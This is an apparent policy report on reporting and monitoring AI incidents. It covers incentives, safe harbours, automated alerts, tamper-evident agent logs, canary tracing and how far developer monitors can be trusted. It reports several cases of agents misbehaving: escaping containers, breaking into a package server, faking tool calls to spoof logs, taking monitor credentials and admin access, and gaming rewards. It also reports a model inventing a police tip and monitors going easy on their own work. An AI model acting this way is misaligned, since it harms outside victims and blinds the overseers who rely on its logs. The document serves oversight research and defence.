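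In the incentive model, a legal duty makes all six companies pay the reporting cost of 10, so each can expect to come out 10 ahead. This works only if the expected penalty for silence exceeds the cost of reporting. If a report costs a company $10 million in legal exposure and lost business, California's maximum of $1 million per violation can't outweigh it, even if the state catches every offender. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill with penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the maximum penalty applied to every day of silence and the company had a 10% chance of getting caught, it would take 100 days for the expected penalty to match the cost of reporting. Doubling the chance of getting caught would cut that to 50 days, as would doubling the fine.

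A purely mandatory regime discourages companies from looking for incidents, while a purely voluntary one attracts companies that already want to share. A mixed regime seems best for AI, with a legal duty to report serious incidents and a separate, protected channel for reporting near misses voluntarily. Different bodies need to receive the two kinds of report, or companies will assume that whatever they tell one will reach the other. A report to the voluntary channel also shouldn't satisfy the legal duty, since a company could otherwise hide a serious incident among its near misses.

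California's law and the October federal guidance already form an incomplete version of this mix, since the guidance doesn't legally protect voluntary reports. Congress is considering both approaches. A bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July would create a voluntary reporting system, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The FRONTIER Act contains a mandatory system, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes and that she may proceed without him.

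### Do safe harbours shield negligence?

Critics of safe harbours can argue that a company should not escape responsibility for carelessness by confessing to it. The worry has some basis. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers in other industries have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. An AI developer might likewise report every embarrassing event to a protected channel so that victims could not use the information.

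The strength of this objection depends on what the safe harbour protects. Giving a developer immunity for any incident it reported would be a bad rule, because OpenAI could have let its agents keep running after the June 27 alarm, reported the breach in July, and owed Hugging Face nothing. A narrower law could protect only the report. Hugging Face could not quote OpenAI's report in court, but it could still sue and demand the original alarm, the logs and the messages in which staff decided to continue. Lawmakers could also withdraw the protection from a company that reported late, destroyed its traces or acted recklessly.

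The protection could also depend on the company warning the victims. A victim can't sue over a break-in it doesn't know about, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. For them, a protected report that comes with a warning is better than hearing nothing, even if they can't use the report itself.

The narrow version leaves much of the legal risk in place, because the victim's lawyers can learn from a warning that there is something to look for and roughly when it happened. In the model, such a safe harbour might reduce the cost of a report from 10 to 7. A company would then report if it saw at least a 6% chance that its rivals would catch it withholding, down from 11%, but a company that expects nobody to notice would still keep quiet. The same protection could remove most of the cost of reporting near misses, where there is usually no victim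 to sue, but for serious incidents it can only supplement a legal duty to report.

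## How could monitoring and notification be automated?

In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet. A few weeks later, Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about a false tip it had already found. Developers have automated much of incident detection, but a person still decides whether to warn outsiders and writes the message. Software could cut the delay in warning them to minutes, but it could also send mistaken warnings just as quickly.

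Experts seem to think this is worth working on. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank work that would make AI more secure. Building trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat information came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

### One alert, seven choices

Suppose a developer's coding agent is testing some software at 02:10 on a Saturday. It comes across the address of a university's file server, guesses a password and lists the files in three folders, although its instructions allow it to use only the developer's own machines. A monitor flags this at 02:25. The designers of an automatic alert need to have made seven choices by then:

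1. **What triggers it?** The network log shows a successful login to a machine that isn't on the permitted list. This is a good trigger because a program can check it without judging what the agent intended. Failed password guesses could also trigger an alert, which would warn the university sooner but produce many more alerts.
2. **What evidence does it carry?** The university needs the time, the agent's network address, the account it used and the folders it opened, so that staff can find the visit in their own logs. They don't need the agent's prompt, which may contain a customer's code.
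3. **How severe is it?** A program can grade the alert from a few facts. The agent got in and is still connected, but it hasn't copied or changed anything. The developer doesn't know whether the folders hold lecture notes or patient records, so it should assume the worse case until someone checks.
4. **Who receives it?** The university comes first. Public registries list a contact for most network addresses, but this may be the university's internet provider. Other developers can get a version that leaves out the university's name.
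5. **Does a human approve it?** If the developer's reviewers work only on weekdays, the university will hear on Monday morning, more than two days later. A compromise is to give the on-call engineer 30 minutes to stop the alert, after which it goes out automatically.
6. **How does the university know that it's genuine?** A message urging someone to change a password looks like a common kind of fraud. The developer can add a digital signature, which the university checks against a key on the developer's website. This proves who sent the message but not that its contents are true.
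7. **What must the recipient do?** The university never agreed to any rules, so the developer can only ask it to confirm receipt, and phone if nobody does. Members of a sharing scheme could agree to more, such as checking their own systems within a day.

A recipient that acts on alerts automatically needs stronger proof of their origin, and probably human approval for any step that is hard to reverse. If the university's software automatically disables any account named in an alert, a false alert locks someone out immediately, and anyone who stole the developer's signing key could lock out thousands of people.

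The alert can leave out most of the evidence only if the developer keeps that evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the possible causes of an incident under the system (such as its training data), the context (such as a prompt injection) and the agent's thinking (such as a misunderstood request). To tell them apart, investigators may need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public reports usually leave out sensitive records such as the agent's chain of thought or browser history. In the university's case, those records could show whether the agent ignored its limits or mistook the server for one of the developer's own.

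### Flight recorders for agents

An agent runs inside a *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that he thinks of the harness as the agent's flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. Investigators also need some assurance that nobody has edited its records.

Cryptography offers a way to do this. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new log entry and the previous hash:

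- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If someone later removes the university login from entry 2, h₂ no longer matches the log. That person could recompute h₂ and every hash after it, so the change is detectable only if an outsider holds a copy of a recent hash.

Checking a chain requires going through every entry. A *Merkle tree* is faster to check because it combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. In a log of about a million entries, the developer can prove that an entry belongs there by supplying 20 other hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The developer can therefore show an investigator the login without showing the rest of the log.

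*NovaFabric* (2026) applies these methods to agents. It packages the record of a whole agent session, signs it, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in a Merkle log. The techniques are well tested, and a public log of website security certificates already uses Merkle trees across the internet. But applying the techniques to agents is still quite new. Existing tools for certifying how software was built assume a fixed sequence of steps, so they work poorly for agents, which branch and may act differently each time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring audit trails on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in common. It also cites an audit log for agents that its developer announced on a forum in 2026 with the words "early users welcome".

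A tamper-evident log reveals later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when written. In July, OpenAI's agents faked tool calls, and a log copied from the agents' own account would have included the fake calls. The harness therefore needs to record each call when executing it, in a place where the agent can't write.

The developer also has to keep the log long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, whereas *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier proposal for activity logs, cites a Google "no logging" option under which the company kept logs for 72 hours.

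### Whose agent is it?

If the university notices the break-in before the developer does, it has to find out whose agent was responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes identifiers for agents. An agent's ID could carry information for responding to incidents and link any helpers the agent starts back to it. Services that expect to deal with agents could refuse any without an ID.

Existing tools such as login tokens and access keys can help show who used a digital service, but they don't cover interactions between two agents. A network address may not reliably identify a particular agent. Attackers can steal agent IDs, and could also use them to target particular agents and their users. IDs help least when an agent breaks into a system, because an agent that guesses the password to an ordinary server doesn't have to show an ID.

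Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a method that doesn't require agents to carry an ID. It relies on the fact that many agents use a model that runs on a vendor's computers, where the vendor logs each request under a customer's account:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team.
2. The body places a *canary*, a distinctive piece of text such as the code RMA-7T4Q19, where the agent will read it.
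3. The agent passes the text to its model, and the vendor's log records it.
4. The body asks vendors to search for the code within a narrow period.
5. The vendor that finds it identifies the account, and can warn the customer or stop the agent.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. A malicious operator could filter out odd codes or reword everything the agent reads, so the researchers also designed *semantic canaries*. These are features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject, page type and layout on a website, so removing them makes the agent worse at its job.

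Hugging Face might have benefited from this method, since the agents were active on its systems for more than four days. It could have left a file containing a code and had an authorised body ask the few companies capable of running such agents to search for the code. But OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its own evaluations as well as its customers' accounts. The protocol also assumes that the vendor handles requests faithfully, which is a bigger assumption when the agent belongs to the vendor. The protocol doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, so it wouldn't help against someone who had stolen the weights.

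### Sharing a warning without sharing the data

Once a developer knows how an incident happened, it can turn the pattern into a *detection rule* that other companies' software can run. If the agent reached the university through a package server, for example, the rule might raise an alarm whenever a test agent uses a package server to request something from an unlisted address. Such a rule is more useful to other developers than the first agent's network address, because their agents will have different addresses.

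According to the Linux Foundation, SAFE's draft envisages a shared catalogue of such rules, along with "machine-readable policies". Computer security already has standard formats for describing threats (STIX) and exchanging those descriptions (TAXII). AI developers could probably extend these with fields for what an agent's instructions allowed and which tools it had.

A rule can be free of personal data, but the evidence behind it often isn't. Developers have several ways to limit what they reveal:

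- **Leave it out.** This is the cheapest method and suits a first alert. The university can act without seeing the prompt.
- **Remove it.** Software can flag names and other personal details for a person to delete. Agent traces are long and mostly free text, so software will miss some.
- **Compare hashes.** Two companies can check whether they have seen the same network address by comparing hashes of it. This is weaker than it sounds, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, common type. A computer can hash them all within minutes and look up the answer.
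- **Search locally.** Under the canary protocol, each vendor searches its own logs, and only the one that finds a match has anything to report.
- **Prove a claim without the data.** *NovaFabric* cites research that uses a *zero-knowledge proof* to show how a model scored on an evaluation without revealing its weights. A similar proof that a company had searched all its traces and found nothing would take far more computing.

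Searching locally seems the most promising approach for AI incidents, since it needs no new cryptography and moves very little data. Its weakness is that the other companies must trust that each vendor really searched.

### The US government's automated alerts

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA created in 2016, is the closest precedent already running. It is used to exchange defensive measures and *indicators*, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious network address.

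A participant submits an indicator in a standard format. Software checks it for personal information and passes doubtful cases to an analyst, who removes anything that isn't directly related to the threat. AIS then distributes the indicator through three feeds: one for federal agencies, one for all participants and one for organisations that have signed a closer agreement. Recipients' security tools can read it without anyone retyping it. Participation is free and voluntary.

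The figures come from CISA by way of the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
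| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants halved in 2021. The inspector general blamed this partly on CISA's lack of a plan to recruit and keep organisations that contribute data, The Record reported. The volume of shared indicators collapsed a year later, mostly because of a change in one contributor. According to the security training organisation SANS, a federal partner shared about 9 million indicators in 2021, and its successor shared 16,697 in 2022. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor, a cybersecurity platform that supplied 89% of the public feed and 83% of the federal one.

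The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) found that, despite the high volume of alerts, most indicators had too little context for recipients to act on them. An indicator might include an address with no explanation of why it was dangerous or whether it still was. Some addresses were known to be harmless and set off false alarms. CISA responded by improving its list of safe addresses and adding a score for whether other sources corroborated an indicator.

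There is little evidence about how useful AIS is, however. The 2022 criticism rests largely on interviews with eight participants. For the 2025 review, the inspector general contacted 135 participants and heard from only 10, all private organisations. Those 10 found AIS useful, but organisations that don't use the feed may have been less likely to respond. AIS cost about $1 million a month to run, or a little over a dollar for each item shared in 2024. Whether that is good value depends on how many of those items stopped an attack.

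AIS was also too much work for small organisations. Some could email a report but didn't have the staff to convert it into the standard format. CISA made agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to help agencies connect, according to Congress's auditor, GAO. An AI alert system would face the same problem with victims such as the university, which is unlikely to install special software in case an agent breaks in, so the alert also has to work as an ordinary email.

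Congress has yet to renew the 2015 information-sharing act, the law behind AIS. The House-passed defence bill would extend the act and require the government to keep a real-time sharing capability, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. CISA said in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to end AIS even if the law lapsed.

### Too many alerts

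Sharing alerts across a network multiplies the time wasted on a false alarm, because every recipient has to check it. Suppose six developers each forward one false alert a day to the other five. That makes 6 × 5 = 30 false deliveries a day, or about 11,000 a year. If each developer also sends the others one real alert a month, there are 360 real deliveries a year, so only about 3% of deliveries are real. If each false alert takes ten minutes to check, the recipients together spend five hours a day on them.

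With n developers, there would be n(n − 1) false deliveries per day, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of developers. Twenty developers would create 380 a day, and a hundred would create 9,900.

The table compares three remedies for the network of six, using invented but fairly generous assumptions:

| Remedy | Assumption | False deliveries that interrupt someone, per year | Main drawback |
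|---|---|---|---|
| None | | About 11,000 | People stop reading |
| Severity tiers | Only one false alert in ten gets the top grade, and the rest go into a daily digest | About 1,100 | A real alert with too low a grade waits in the digest |
| Human review by the sender | The reviewer stops nine false alerts in ten | About 1,100 | Delay, and a chance to bury bad news |
| Corroboration | Alerts fall evenly into 1,000 kinds, and each waits until another developer reports the same kind that day | About 55 | The first developer to find a new problem can't warn anyone |

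Human review takes less time overall if the sender does it instead of the recipients, because one check replaces five. The six developers would together spend one hour a day on review instead of five. But reviewers can fall behind as the volume rises. Chocron and colleagues describe this happening to NIST's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, where submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed a record number of entries in 2025, but its backlog kept growing until it had to put the riskiest ones first, in effect adding severity tiers to human review.

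Requiring corroboration would have blocked the most valuable warning of 2026, although it looks by far the best in the table. In early July, OpenAI may have been the only developer that knew its agents had taken over a package server. If its alert had needed a matching report from a second developer, it would have had to wait until another company's agents did the same thing. The calculation also assumes that false alerts are independent. If all six developers install the same faulty detection rule, a routine software update could trigger false alerts at all six at once, and each would seem to confirm the others.

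It makes more sense to send uncorroborated alerts at a lower priority and raise the priority when confirmation arrives. The best confirmation often comes from the victim, whose evidence doesn't depend on the developer's monitor. The university, for example, can check its own log for a login at 02:10.

Most alerts also don't need to reach a person. If an alert names the affected software and version in a fixed field, the recipient's computer can file it without notifying anyone when the company doesn't use that software. This would spare staff many irrelevant alerts about package servers, but it wouldn't help with a warning that agents in offline tests have started looking for a way out of the test environment, because that could apply to any developer.

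### Should an AI system raise the alarm itself?

In the university example, the alert follows rules that people wrote in advance. A more ambitious proposal would let an AI system decide for itself that somebody outside needs to know. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle under strict conditions. Some models can already do something like it. The paper describes a test called WhistleBench, which measures how likely a model is to send information to recipients such as a compliance team, a government agency or the media when no user asked it to.

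One argument for this is speed. A model that monitors an agent can warn the university within seconds, at any hour, and doesn't risk being fired for it as an employee might. It could also disclose things that a company would prefer to keep quiet. Slavkovik and colleagues emphasise that companies know much more about their products than users do. In their main example, a website uses software to record whether visitors consent to tracking, and the software detects that the site ignores refusals. It alerts the company first, then an auditor if nothing changes, and eventually the users and regulators.

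The main argument against letting models report to authorities themselves is that the reports may be false. Claude invented a murder tip and sent it to the police without anyone trying to deceive it. Someone trying to deceive an agent could plant forged invoices in a company's files and wait for the agent to report a fraud. Developers also test models with invented crimes, so a model that can contact the police could report a test scenario that it mistook for reality. An attacker could also use a reporting channel to steal a company's secrets by persuading an agent that a competitor's inbox belongs to a regulator.

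Slavkovik and colleagues try to deal with these risks by limiting what counts as protected whistleblowing. A report must meet all of these conditions:

- it goes through an authorised channel
- it accuses the company behind the system, not the user
- the system had legitimate access to what it discloses
- it alleges serious wrongdoing
- reliable evidence doesn't contradict it
- it goes to the company's own compliance staff first, unless the matter is urgent

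An urgent report can go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. The system that receives a report replaces the sender's identity with a pseudonym and keeps the real one in a vault that only designated investigators can open.

The authorised channel deals well with the fake inbox. The evidence test is weaker, because it removes claims that contradict the record, and a careful forger will make the record match the claims. The definition of "urgent" also matters, since anyone who wants to misuse the system will make the matter look urgent. Pseudonyms may protect a human whistleblower, but a company that dislikes a model's reports can retrain every copy of the model without knowing which one sent them.

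The proposal is a sketch in a five-page paper. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that current systems are closer to auditors than to whistleblowers, because they don't recognise that something is illegal or unethical. It is also legally unclear whether the EU's whistleblower protections cover an engineer who builds a reporting machine, or who is liable when the machine is wrong.

An AI system's freedom to send reports without human approval should depend on how much harm a false report would do. If a monitor wrongly tells a university about a computer break-in, someone checks a log and perhaps changes a password, so an automatic message is a reasonable risk. A false crime report to the police could lead officers to search an innocent person's home. A monitor could still draft that report and attach the evidence, but a person should decide whether to send it.

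## What goes wrong when a developer monitors its own systems?

A developer that monitors its own AI systems can miss an incident, or play it down, for three reasons. The company has a stake in how it classifies what it finds. The monitor may be closely related to the model it watches and make the same mistakes. The agents being monitored may have access to the monitoring software or have written some of it. These problems need different remedies, because even an honest company's monitor can have blind spots, and improving the monitor doesn't keep a company from classifying alerts in its own favor.

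### The case for self-monitoring

A developer can read an agent's traces as they are produced and run activation probes, which need access to the model's internals. Outsiders usually start later. In September, OpenAI's monitors flagged within 15 minutes that a model had escaped to the internet during training. Outside researchers studied the Hugging Face breach after it had ended, and they needed three visits over 18 days to understand it.

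METR's team also needed OpenAI's help. METR reports that the team questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put together the data. An OpenAI researcher worked with the team to examine 18.8 million package server entries missing from the team's own copy.

Another reason for developers to do their own monitoring is that traces can contain secrets, such as customers' code, training methods and working attacks on other people's software. Anyone who knows exactly how a monitor works can also avoid it more easily. Developers have a selfish reason to want good monitors, because their own agents can attack them too, as OpenAI's did.

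So the developer should probably run the first monitor, but that doesn't mean only the developer should read the traces or decide what an alert means.

### Who decides what happened?

How a company labels an event can determine whether it reports the event, delays a release or retrains a model. A lot of money may depend on that label. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. This pressure can affect the label even when staff are honest. If the cause could be either a misconfigured network or a model that ignores its limits, staff with a launch next month will find the network easier to blame. Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins, which it later withdrew, erred in this direction.

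OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is more direct about the company's own case and describes the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. It also says that the models were running under reduced safeguards and that the main one was an internal research model. Both points make the breach sound less relevant to customers. But METR estimates that about 5% of the agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. METR couldn't check whether the research model would have influenced later products, for example by generating their training data, because that was outside the agreed scope.

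One of the agreement's seven questions, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the benchmark contributed to the agents' behaviour. The benchmark did contribute. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Anyone else who runs the benchmark needs to know this, but the finding also moves some of the blame away from OpenAI's training.

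OpenAI also published evidence against its own training, which a company that cared only about its reputation would have left out. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. One agent got the reward after using a vulnerability to read the program it was supposed to recreate and copying the answer.

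One safeguard that takes little effort is to write the classification rules before an incident and have someone with no responsibility for the next release apply them. The company should also record each change of label and the reason for it. Whoever applies the rules still works for the company, which weakens this safeguard.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

Some agents check their own work, for example by reviewing code they have just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects their judgments. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated code and actions for correctness or risk. In the baseline, the user supplied the action in a new conversation, while the other versions presented the same action as the model's own work.

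Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one coding test, a monitor ranked a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it rated the patches in the same response in which it wrote them. In another test, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Extreme swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

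Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias, and letting it reason more did not reliably remove it. The position of the action in the conversation mattered much more, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by giving each trace to a fresh copy of the monitor. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weak or absent for actions by other models or people, so a developer that tests its monitor on a fixed set of other models' misbehavior may never notice it.

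The effect doesn't always appear. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. The model, which had apparently written the material, found the errors about as well in the original session as in a new one.

A fresh copy of a model might still favour work that resembles its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using nine models to judge 39 models. The models answered 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar two models were. The judges marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

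Measuring similarity takes some care, because two good models will agree often just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. A standard measure therefore takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

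If the two models agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability each model gave to each answer.

All nine judge models gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Greater accuracy explained some of this, because the similar models were often more accurate too, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its much smaller sibling as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

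Judge models may rate their own family's models higher for reasons other than favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cautions that higher ratings can also reflect better work. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign that judges were easier on models from their own family. Shared mistakes look like a more serious problem for monitoring than favouritism, since a developer may not avoid them by buying its monitor from someone else.

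### Do different models miss the same things?

Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad runs together miss only 1% if their errors are independent (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But if their errors are correlated, so that the second monitor misses 60% of the bad runs the first one misses, together they miss 6%.

Kim and colleagues also compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guesses. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. So models go wrong in similar ways, but these figures don't measure how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. They also don't carry over to monitors that can only flag a run or pass it, because any two such monitors that miss a bad run give the same wrong answer.

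Their results suggest that choosing a different company helps less than one might hope. Among the 71 models, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel and colleagues similarly found, across 130 models, that the more capable models were, the more their mistakes resembled those of equally capable models from other developers.

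Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. They were right 91–93% of the time, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.07 for frontier models paired with small open models.

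These correlations make it possible to estimate how much a second monitor would add. If two monitors miss shares p and q of bad runs, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The table applies this to a first monitor that misses 10% of bad runs. It uses an assumed miss rate of 34% for a small open model, because small open models were right 66% of the time in the experiment.

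| Second monitor | Misses alone | Correlation of errors | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| Frontier model from another developer | 10% | 0.56 | 6% |
| Small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 4.4% |
| Identical copy | 10% | 1 | 10% |

A much weaker monitor could therefore add more than a second strong one, if its errors are different enough. It would probably also raise many more false alarms, which the calculation ignores. In Hossain and colleagues' own results, adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the amount of independent information, but a majority vote of all 11 was right less often (91.5%) than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

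The correlation of 0.56 is uncertain because models this accurate made only about 30 errors each. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68, which would put the joint misses between about 5% and 7%. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the correlation, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors hardly changed the result for ten judges built on open models, but those judges made far more mistakes of their own, so the check is less reassuring for frontier models.

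Other experiments also find a lot of overlap:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.
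- In a fact-checking test, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that two large models from different families made more similar errors (0.78 on a scale where 1 is identical) than a large and a small model from the same family (0.52).

Some results favour combining models from different developers. In Song's experiment, two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it differed from Claude. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a clearer gain on competition mathematics. With 12 candidate answers, choosing the one that a panel of different models supported beat choosing one model's most frequent answer by 20 percentage points.

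None of these experiments tested monitors on agents' traces. Song's is probably the closest, since a reviewer had to find planted faults in long material, but it is a small study by a single author. A developer can measure how much its own monitors' misses overlap by running the monitors on the same staged incidents, but it will need many incidents. If the first monitor misses 10% of 100 staged incidents, there are only ten misses, too few to tell whether the second monitor misses 30% or 60% of the incidents the first one missed. With 1,000 staged incidents, there would be about 100 misses.

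These errors can all arise unintentionally, but a monitor could also deliberately protect an agent if the two models were pursuing the same goal.

### When agents can reach the monitor

Even an accurate, independent monitor can fail if the agent can alter the monitor or its inputs. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the security tool that had flagged them. They also gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Axios reports that in a separate test, another model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to create a new administrator credential. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

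The agents also learned to alter the record of their actions. They broke out of their container and replaced part of the system that executed their commands, so they could appear to run one command while running another. In one test, an agent seemed to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST". The transcript still showed the steps used to set this up. METR's classifier found clear evidence of faked calls in at least 96 transcripts but missed others, including some by the agent that had started the message board.

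An agent can weaken a monitor without attacking it. A developer's coding agent might write the program that selects which traces the monitor reads, and a small bug in that program could leave a whole category of runs unmonitored. If the same model then reviews its own code, the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured makes it more likely to miss the bug.

The remedies come from ordinary security practice. Developers can keep logs outside the agents' reach, give the monitor separate credentials, and require a person to approve any change to the monitor's code. They can also run staged incidents after every change, which would reveal many accidental gaps. These measures slow engineers down, and the approval requirement fails if the person approves a thousand lines of generated code without understanding them.

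### What outsiders could check at OpenAI

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face breach, on terms the two sides agreed on July 29. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report. METR could say whether the redactions had removed anything important, and it stated that, apart from those noted in the report, none had removed anything important to its conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company separately hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

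METR had recently described what a thorough investigation would need, as The Decoder reported. The table compares this with what it got.

| Needed for a thorough investigation | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, and not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
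| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data, to find the cause | Outside the scope |

OpenAI says it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from testing how the model would behave in similar situations.

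OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers noted gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for use of the message board. METR says the additional transcripts led it to expand and revise its report significantly. To check for missing agents, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other outside investigators could use this check instead of relying on a company's assurance that its data are complete.

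With this access, METR could establish how the agents organised themselves and why they joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task. METR also found that the agents had been trying to fool a check that didn't exist, because OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read their transcripts.

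METR's investigation did not cover whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into OpenAI's systems, or whether they used the message board to attack anyone else. METR couldn't rule out subtler faking that it had missed. It also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had gained administrator access to the system by then, though it thought this unlikely.

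The investigation also had the same weakness as a developer's own monitoring. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One did not say explicitly that a change submitted to Hugging Face with stolen credentials and an innocent-sounding description was malicious. METR saw no clear case of lying, but said it might have missed one.

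### A monitor from another developer

OpenAI could have Claude monitor its agents, and Anthropic could use GPT. This would avoid any preference a model has for its own family. If the correlation of 0.56 carries over to monitoring, the second monitor would catch only about four in ten of the incidents that the first misses, though that might still be very useful. However, a rival's servers would normally have to process the traces, which would expose confidential information. A small open model avoids this problem because the developer can run it on its own computers.

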